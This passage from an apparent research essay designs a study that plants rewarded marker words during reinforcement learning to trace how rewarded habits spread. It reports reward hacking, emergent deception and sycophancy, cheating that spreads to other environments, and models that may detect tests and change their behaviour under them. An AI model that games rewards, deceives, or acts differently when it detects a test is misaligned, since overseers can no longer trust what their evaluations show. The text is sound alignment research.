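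Even then, the estimate would depend on which harms the tests covered. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They used 3,202 test questions to measure eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed in which behaviours had changed. A tracer that predicted the overall rate could therefore still give a wrong estimate of deception.

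Domingues and colleagues also left out test questions on the subject of the training data, and compared most of the models with copies trained on harmless answers to the same prompts. Those copies showed almost no misalignment, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning in general explains the effect. But surface features of the answers, such as length, can matter a great deal. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples seemed to remove misalignment almost at once, but most of this apparent improvement disappeared when the researchers made the lengths of the examples similar.

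### Why planted quirks are easier to find

Experimenters who plant a habit don't have to rely on the cases that people happen to notice, but planted habits may not behave like natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with planted properties, such as false beliefs about baking or a liking for cats. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference between their internal states at each of the first five tokens.

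The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, yet the differences revealed its subject. Fine-tuning on sequences of numbers had given one model a preference for cats, and the word most strongly associated with its difference was "cat". When the researchers amplified this difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about coffee for cat lovers. They also gave the differences to an auditing agent based on GPT-5. Compared with agents that could only talk to the models, it was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

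The researchers suspect the traces come from overfitting to training examples that share one theme. A natural habit like the goblin habit develops alongside many other changes, so its trace is probably much fainter. An auditing method that reliably finds planted quirks could then fail on natural ones.

Narrow training may also exaggerate spread. If a planted theme affects the model's internal state even on random text, it could make the habit appear in conditions where a natural habit would not. Mixing unrelated pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, although some models then learned the intended property less well. Similar mixing also weakened the transfer of Truthful AI's bees and crows. All 33 models were trained by imitation, so it is unclear whether a habit planted by reward would leave such a readable trace.

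## How a planted tracer study would be designed

No developer seems to have published a full-scale training run in which it planted a harmless rewarded habit to map where the habit spread, and there seems to be no detailed public proposal for one. But a design can borrow most of its parts from experiments with other aims.

### The nearest published studies

The most realistic study of this kind comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) took an otherwise standard reinforcement learning mix and added a small share of conversations that reward traits such as honesty and openness to correction. They compared the resulting model with models trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computing, and it did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks. When the added conversations were only about health,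 behaviour also improved in other subjects, so the effect of a reward spread between domains in something close to a production run. Honesty is a poor tracer, though, because graders for ordinary tasks probably favour it too and a string search can't count it.

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI researchers also planted dispositions before reinforcement learning. They trained a model similar to o4-mini on fictional scenarios about AI systems, then put it through reinforcement learning for capabilities to see how far the effect carried. This tests whether a planted disposition lasts, but not where a reward spreads.

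Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, raised 24 traits one at a time in three models, using prompts, imitation or GRPO, and measured the side effects on the other 23. The side effects of imitation and GRPO correlated at only 0.42, so a study of how reward spreads should use reward to plant its markers, even though imitation is easier.

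### Three markers and two conditions

The simplest useful design has two training conditions and three marker words. Condition A might be a tutoring persona and condition B a persona that summarises documents. The words might be "lantern", "kettle" and "trellis", used as comparisons. The experimenters would proceed as follows:

1. Measure each word's baseline rate in both conditions, and keep only words with similar rates.
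2. Swap the words for one another in existing answers and score the answers again, to check that no ordinary grader prefers one of them.
3. During reinforcement learning, pay a small bonus for one word in A only and for another in B only. Leave the third unrewarded.
4. Repeat with the words in different roles.
5. Train control models in the same way without any bonus.
6. Count all three words in A, in B and in conditions that no bonus touched.

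Rotating the roles takes three runs:

| Role | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus in A | lantern | kettle | trellis |
| Bonus in B | kettle | trellis | lantern |
| No bonus | trellis | lantern | kettle |

Suppose that the change in a word's log-odds in some condition *C* is a sum of three parts: a general drift *d* that affects all three words, an ease *e* that belongs to the word, and a reach *a* or *b* if the word earned its bonus in A or B. Over the three runs every word fills every role once, so the average ease *ē* is the same for each role:

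$$\underbrace{(d + \bar e + a)}_{\text{bonus in A}} - \underbrace{(d + \bar e)}_{\text{no bonus}} = a$$

This measures how far A's reward reached into *C*. Swapping only two of the words, as *Story Imprinting* did with bees and crows, would give the difference between *a* and *b* but not their separate values.

If "trellis", the unrewarded word, rises in the rewarded runs but not in the controls, the bonuses have probably taught the model to use more homely comparisons in general. If it rises in both, ordinary training is responsible. The drift from ordinary training can be large. Hunter and colleagues predicted the effect of imitation training on a trait from the average effect of training on other traits, and their predictions correlated with the results at 0.58. In one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the drift was back towards the base model, as if almost any further training undid some of what preference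 training had taught.

The conditions without bonuses should differ from A by varying amounts. One could keep A's persona and change the task, another could keep the task and change the persona, and a third could keep both and change the language. If the answers were in Korean, the program would have to count the Korean word for "lantern" as well as the English one. The condition least like A might be agentic work, where the model uses tools for many steps and a word could turn up in code comments, messages or reasoning. The experimenters should rank the conditions by their similarity to A before training, perhaps by comparing the model's internal states, so that nobody can choose a ranking to fit the result. They should include very different conditions even if they expect no effect there, since the cheating in Redwood's experiments spread to environments unlike those in training.

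### How each route would look

To separate the routes, the experimenters would also train fresh copies of the starting model on the rewarded model's answers from A. They would give other copies of the rewarded model documents that describe graders as disliking the marker, as Højmark and colleagues did with coding styles. Here are invented rates in B for a word that earned its bonus in A, per 10,000 responses, with a baseline of 10:

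| Route | Rewarded model | Control without bonus | Rewarded model, told that graders dislike the word | Fresh copy trained on A's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared parameters | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Reused text | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| B's own grader | 40 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Beliefs about graders | 40 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

Real results would be messier. A fresh copy also has shared parameters, so a habit that spreads easily under reward would probably spread somewhat under imitation too. The documents in the third column mention the word, which could itself make the word more common, so the study would need a second set of documents that describes graders as liking the word, for comparison.

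### How many responses

For two groups with true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual formula for the number of responses in each is:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. Distinguishing a rate of 2 in 10,000 from 1 in 10,000 then takes about 235,000 responses per group, while distinguishing 20 in 10,000 from 10 in 10,000 takes about 23,500. In both cases, one group contains about 47 hits and the other about 24, because the precision depends almost entirely on the number of hits.

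Larger effects take far fewer responses to detect. A tripling from 1 in 10,000 needs about 78,000 per group. Making many comparisons takes more responses. Three words in six conditions give 18 comparisons, and about one would look significant by chance at the 5% level. Dividing the 5% by 18 to prevent this raises the 235,000 responses per group to about 440,000.

### Why training runs are the unit

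These numbers are enough to show that two particular models differ, but not that the reward caused the difference. Two models trained identically except for the random seed will also use a word at different rates, and a large enough sample will reveal that difference too. Sampling more responses from each model doesn't remove this variation, because all of a model's responses come from the same training run.

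In one combination where Kim and Choi established that a judge's preference had reached the model, the effect appeared in only 12 of 16 pairs of runs. An experimenter with a single pair would have had about a one in four chance of seeing the opposite effect. Hunter and colleagues trained most of their combinations only once, which they list as a limitation.

Let τ be the standard deviation between runs of the logarithm of a word's rate, *R* the number of runs in each group, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ the total hits in the two groups. The standard error of the difference between the groups' log-rates is then roughly:

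$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2\tau^2}{R} + \frac{1}{h_1} + \frac{1}{h_2}}$$

More responses shrink only the last two terms. Suppose τ is 0.5, so a run's rate is typically off by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. With one run per group, the standard error is at least 0.71, while a doubling changes the log rate by only 0.69, so no number of responses could make the study informative. Even with unlimited responses, it would take nine runs per group to detect a doubling 80% of the time. With 16 runs per group and a baseline of 1 in 10,000, about 31,000 responses from each run would be enough.

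The value of τ is invented, and a pilot study would have to measure it. Pairing runs, as Kim and Choi did, can reduce τ. They randomly flipped the signs of the differences within pairs to test whether those differences tended in one direction. That test needs at least six pairs to reach p < 0.05, since with five the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

This study would be affordable for small models. Prime Intellect reports a cost of $0.64 per run, so 32 training runs would cost about $20, plus the cost of generating the responses.

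### Measuring rare words more cheaply

The easiest way to reduce the sample size is to choose better prompts. If "lantern" is ten times as common in explanations as in other answers, counting only explanations cuts the sample by a factor of ten, provided that training multiplies the rate equally in both. The result then applies only to explanations. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the data most worth evaluating. A similar method could find prompts where a marker could fit, but the experimenters would have to choose the prompts before training and use the same ones for every model.

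Log-probability scoring takes even less compute, but it covers only chosen positions in an answer and may detect changes that no user would see.

A third possibility is importance sampling. The experimenters build a second model, *q*, that uses the word often, and correct for the exaggeration. If *p* is the model under study and *y*₁ to *y<sub>N</sub>* are responses from *q*, the estimated rate is:

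$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf 1[\,y_i \text{ contains the word}\,]\;\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

A response that *q* is a thousand times as likely as *p* to produce counts as a thousandth of a hit. This weighting works only if *q* uses the word in the same ways as *p*. If *p* uses "lantern" as a metaphor for ideas and *q* mostly uses it when writing about camping, the estimate will usually be too low.

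Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, tested how well such second models imitate the original model. They drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from a small Qwen model and searched them for patterns such as profanity, with rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. No method achieved accuracy with little compute. System prompts took little compute but stopped improving. Fine-tuning on real examples matched them only after about a million model calls, and each fine-tuned model covered only one prompt. For a word that appears once in 10,000 responses, sampling a few hundred thousand ordinary responses would probably take less compute than building a second model, and the results would certainly be easier to trust.

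### Choosing the words and the bonus

It is better to start with words the model already uses occasionally. If a word is too natural, some of the ordinary graders will favor it, and users will bring it up themselves. A word that is too strange can change the text around it, as "Tuesday" may have done in Prime Intellect's forest stories, and a reward model may penalize it wherever it appears. The experimenters might also have to teach the model a very rare word by imitation first, which could exaggerate its later spread, as it did with "goblin" in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

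The bonus has to be large enough to instill the habit without disrupting the task. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) shows how a reward can dominate a model's output. A policy trained only on a reward model's scores ended up putting "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt. In clinical counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Nobody had planted either habit, so a planted study should also track words outside its list.

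Since GRPO can turn a tiny bonus into a large advantage, the experimenters could add the bonus to the advantage as a fixed amount after dividing by the group's standard deviation, so that it stays equally small on every prompt. They could also stop giving the bonus once the word appears in, say, 5% of A's responses. To check for distortion, they would compare task scores with those of the control runs, as Chen and colleagues did.

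The study also needs to check that the planted habit is harmless. In all three models that Hunter and colleagues tested, imitation training for cooperation also made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests. A stock comparison is much narrower than a trait like cooperation and should be safer, but running the usual safety tests on the rewarded and control models takes little effort.

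### Models that notice the test

The bonus never appears in the policy's input, but the policy may still infer that something is unusual. OpenAI reports that reasoning about the testing situation increased during reinforcement learning in o3 and newer models. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that reasons at great length about an environment's real purpose, especially when topics like reward come up.

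A model that infers that "lantern" is rewarded could use the word wherever a prompt seems likely to be graded, and the experimenters might mistake this for spread through shared parameters. It could also avoid the word in anything that looks like a test. Taking prompts from ordinary use would make the test harder to recognize. The experimenters should also search the model's reasoning for remarks about the word and report how often they occur. Finding none would be only weak evidence against these problems, since a model can respond to signs of grading without mentioning them in its reasoning.

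### Leaks into later models

A marker, such as a comparison to a lantern, can outlive the study if somebody reuses the model's outputs. This can happen even if companies mostly select outputs for reuse because they solve problems, not because they express a model's habits, an objection that Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* considers. A correct proof is still correct if it includes a lantern comparison, so selecting for success would not remove the marker.

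In a related experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers written by three other models, and its traits tended to shift towards those of the writer. The correlation was 0.90 for one writer and 0.71 for another, but only 0.38 for the third, which was no better than chance.

The experimenters should therefore label every output of a rewarded model and keep it out of other training data. Deleting only the answers that contain a marker would be less safe, because the remaining text might carry a hidden signal. Published transcripts also need a label, since other developers may collect them from the web.

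### Telling users

If the models reach the public, revealing the word would distort the count, because people would joke about it and put it in their prompts, as they did with goblins. A developer could instead announce the study in advance without naming the word, and say what kind of habit it involves, which uses it excludes and when it will end. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the word list, which reveals nothing at the time but lets anyone check later that the list didn't change. It would be sensible to exclude medical and legal answers, and text that customers pay for and publish under their own names.

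### Checking that the habit is gone

The surest way to remove the habit is to discard the rewarded model and go back to a checkpoint from before the bonus. A developer that wants to keep the model has to train the habit away and then show that this worked. Penalising the habit may not be enough, because in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* some behaviours persisted even though training penalised them.

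A low count under ordinary prompts isn't enough either. In the Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which examined more serious behaviour, safety training with chat-style prompts made a reward-hacking model behave well in chat-style tests, but the model still misbehaved in agentic tasks. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) confirms that misaligned behaviour can return under prompts that resemble or negate the training prompt, and reports that how strongly it returned varied widely between seeds.

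The check should therefore cover A's original prompt, rewordings and negations of it, every distance in the original study, and the model's reasoning as well as its answers. It should also compare the cleaned model with the controls, because models use ordinary words even without being rewarded for them. Ruling out a lasting doubling of the word's rate from 1 in 10,000 takes as many responses as detecting one did. Finally, the experimenters could reward the word again for a few steps in both the cleaned model and a control. If both start at the same rate and the cleaned model picks up the word faster, some trace of the habit has survived.

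### Research models or production training

There is a strong case for using only research models, because experimenters can train dozens of them, expose no users to them and delete them all afterwards. Planting behaviours in such models is already routine. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours for testing auditing methods. *the goblins are the paperclips* argues that this kind of leakage is a property of the training pipeline, not of the model's capability. If so, developers might learn most of what they need to know from a small model trained in a faithful copy of the pipeline.

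The objection to planting a tracer is that research models may not be faithful copies. The research group Arcadia Alignment argues in *your model organisms might be fried* that planting a behaviour often damages a model in unrelated ways. One set of AuditBench models mentioned fictional names from their training documents in 15.2% of completions, and about two in five of the mentions the group checked were unrelated to the prompt. A tracer study in a model like that would overestimate spread. One of AuditBench's developers replied in the comments that the team had made little use of the Qwen versions, and that one of those versions probably reasoned badly because it was trained without reasoning. Another commenter thought the evidence pointed more to conspicuous quirks than to damaged models. The problem may also be smaller if the tracer is planted with a bonus hidden in an ordinary reinforcement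 learning mix rather than by narrow fine-tuning.

Results carry over between models to some extent. In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, GRPO's side effects in other models predicted its side effects in a given model with a correlation of 0.63. That is high enough to help researchers choose what to test, but they would still need to test the model that people will use. Research models also lack the long sequence of stages, many competing rewards and reuse of outputs that made the goblin case hard to explain.

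A reasonable compromise would be to run the full production pipeline with planted markers on a model that the developer never releases. Few developers would repeat such a run even once, but they could partly make up for the lack of repeated runs by planting more words. Twelve matched words, with four rewarded in A, four in B and four in neither, can be assigned to these roles in 34,650 ways. If the developer picks one assignment at random, it can calculate how often the others would have produced as large a difference by chance. The bonuses would have to be smaller, because twelve markers disturb training more than three. Chance effects in a single run could also affect all twelve words, so the developer would still need repeated runs of smaller models to estimate how much another run might differ.
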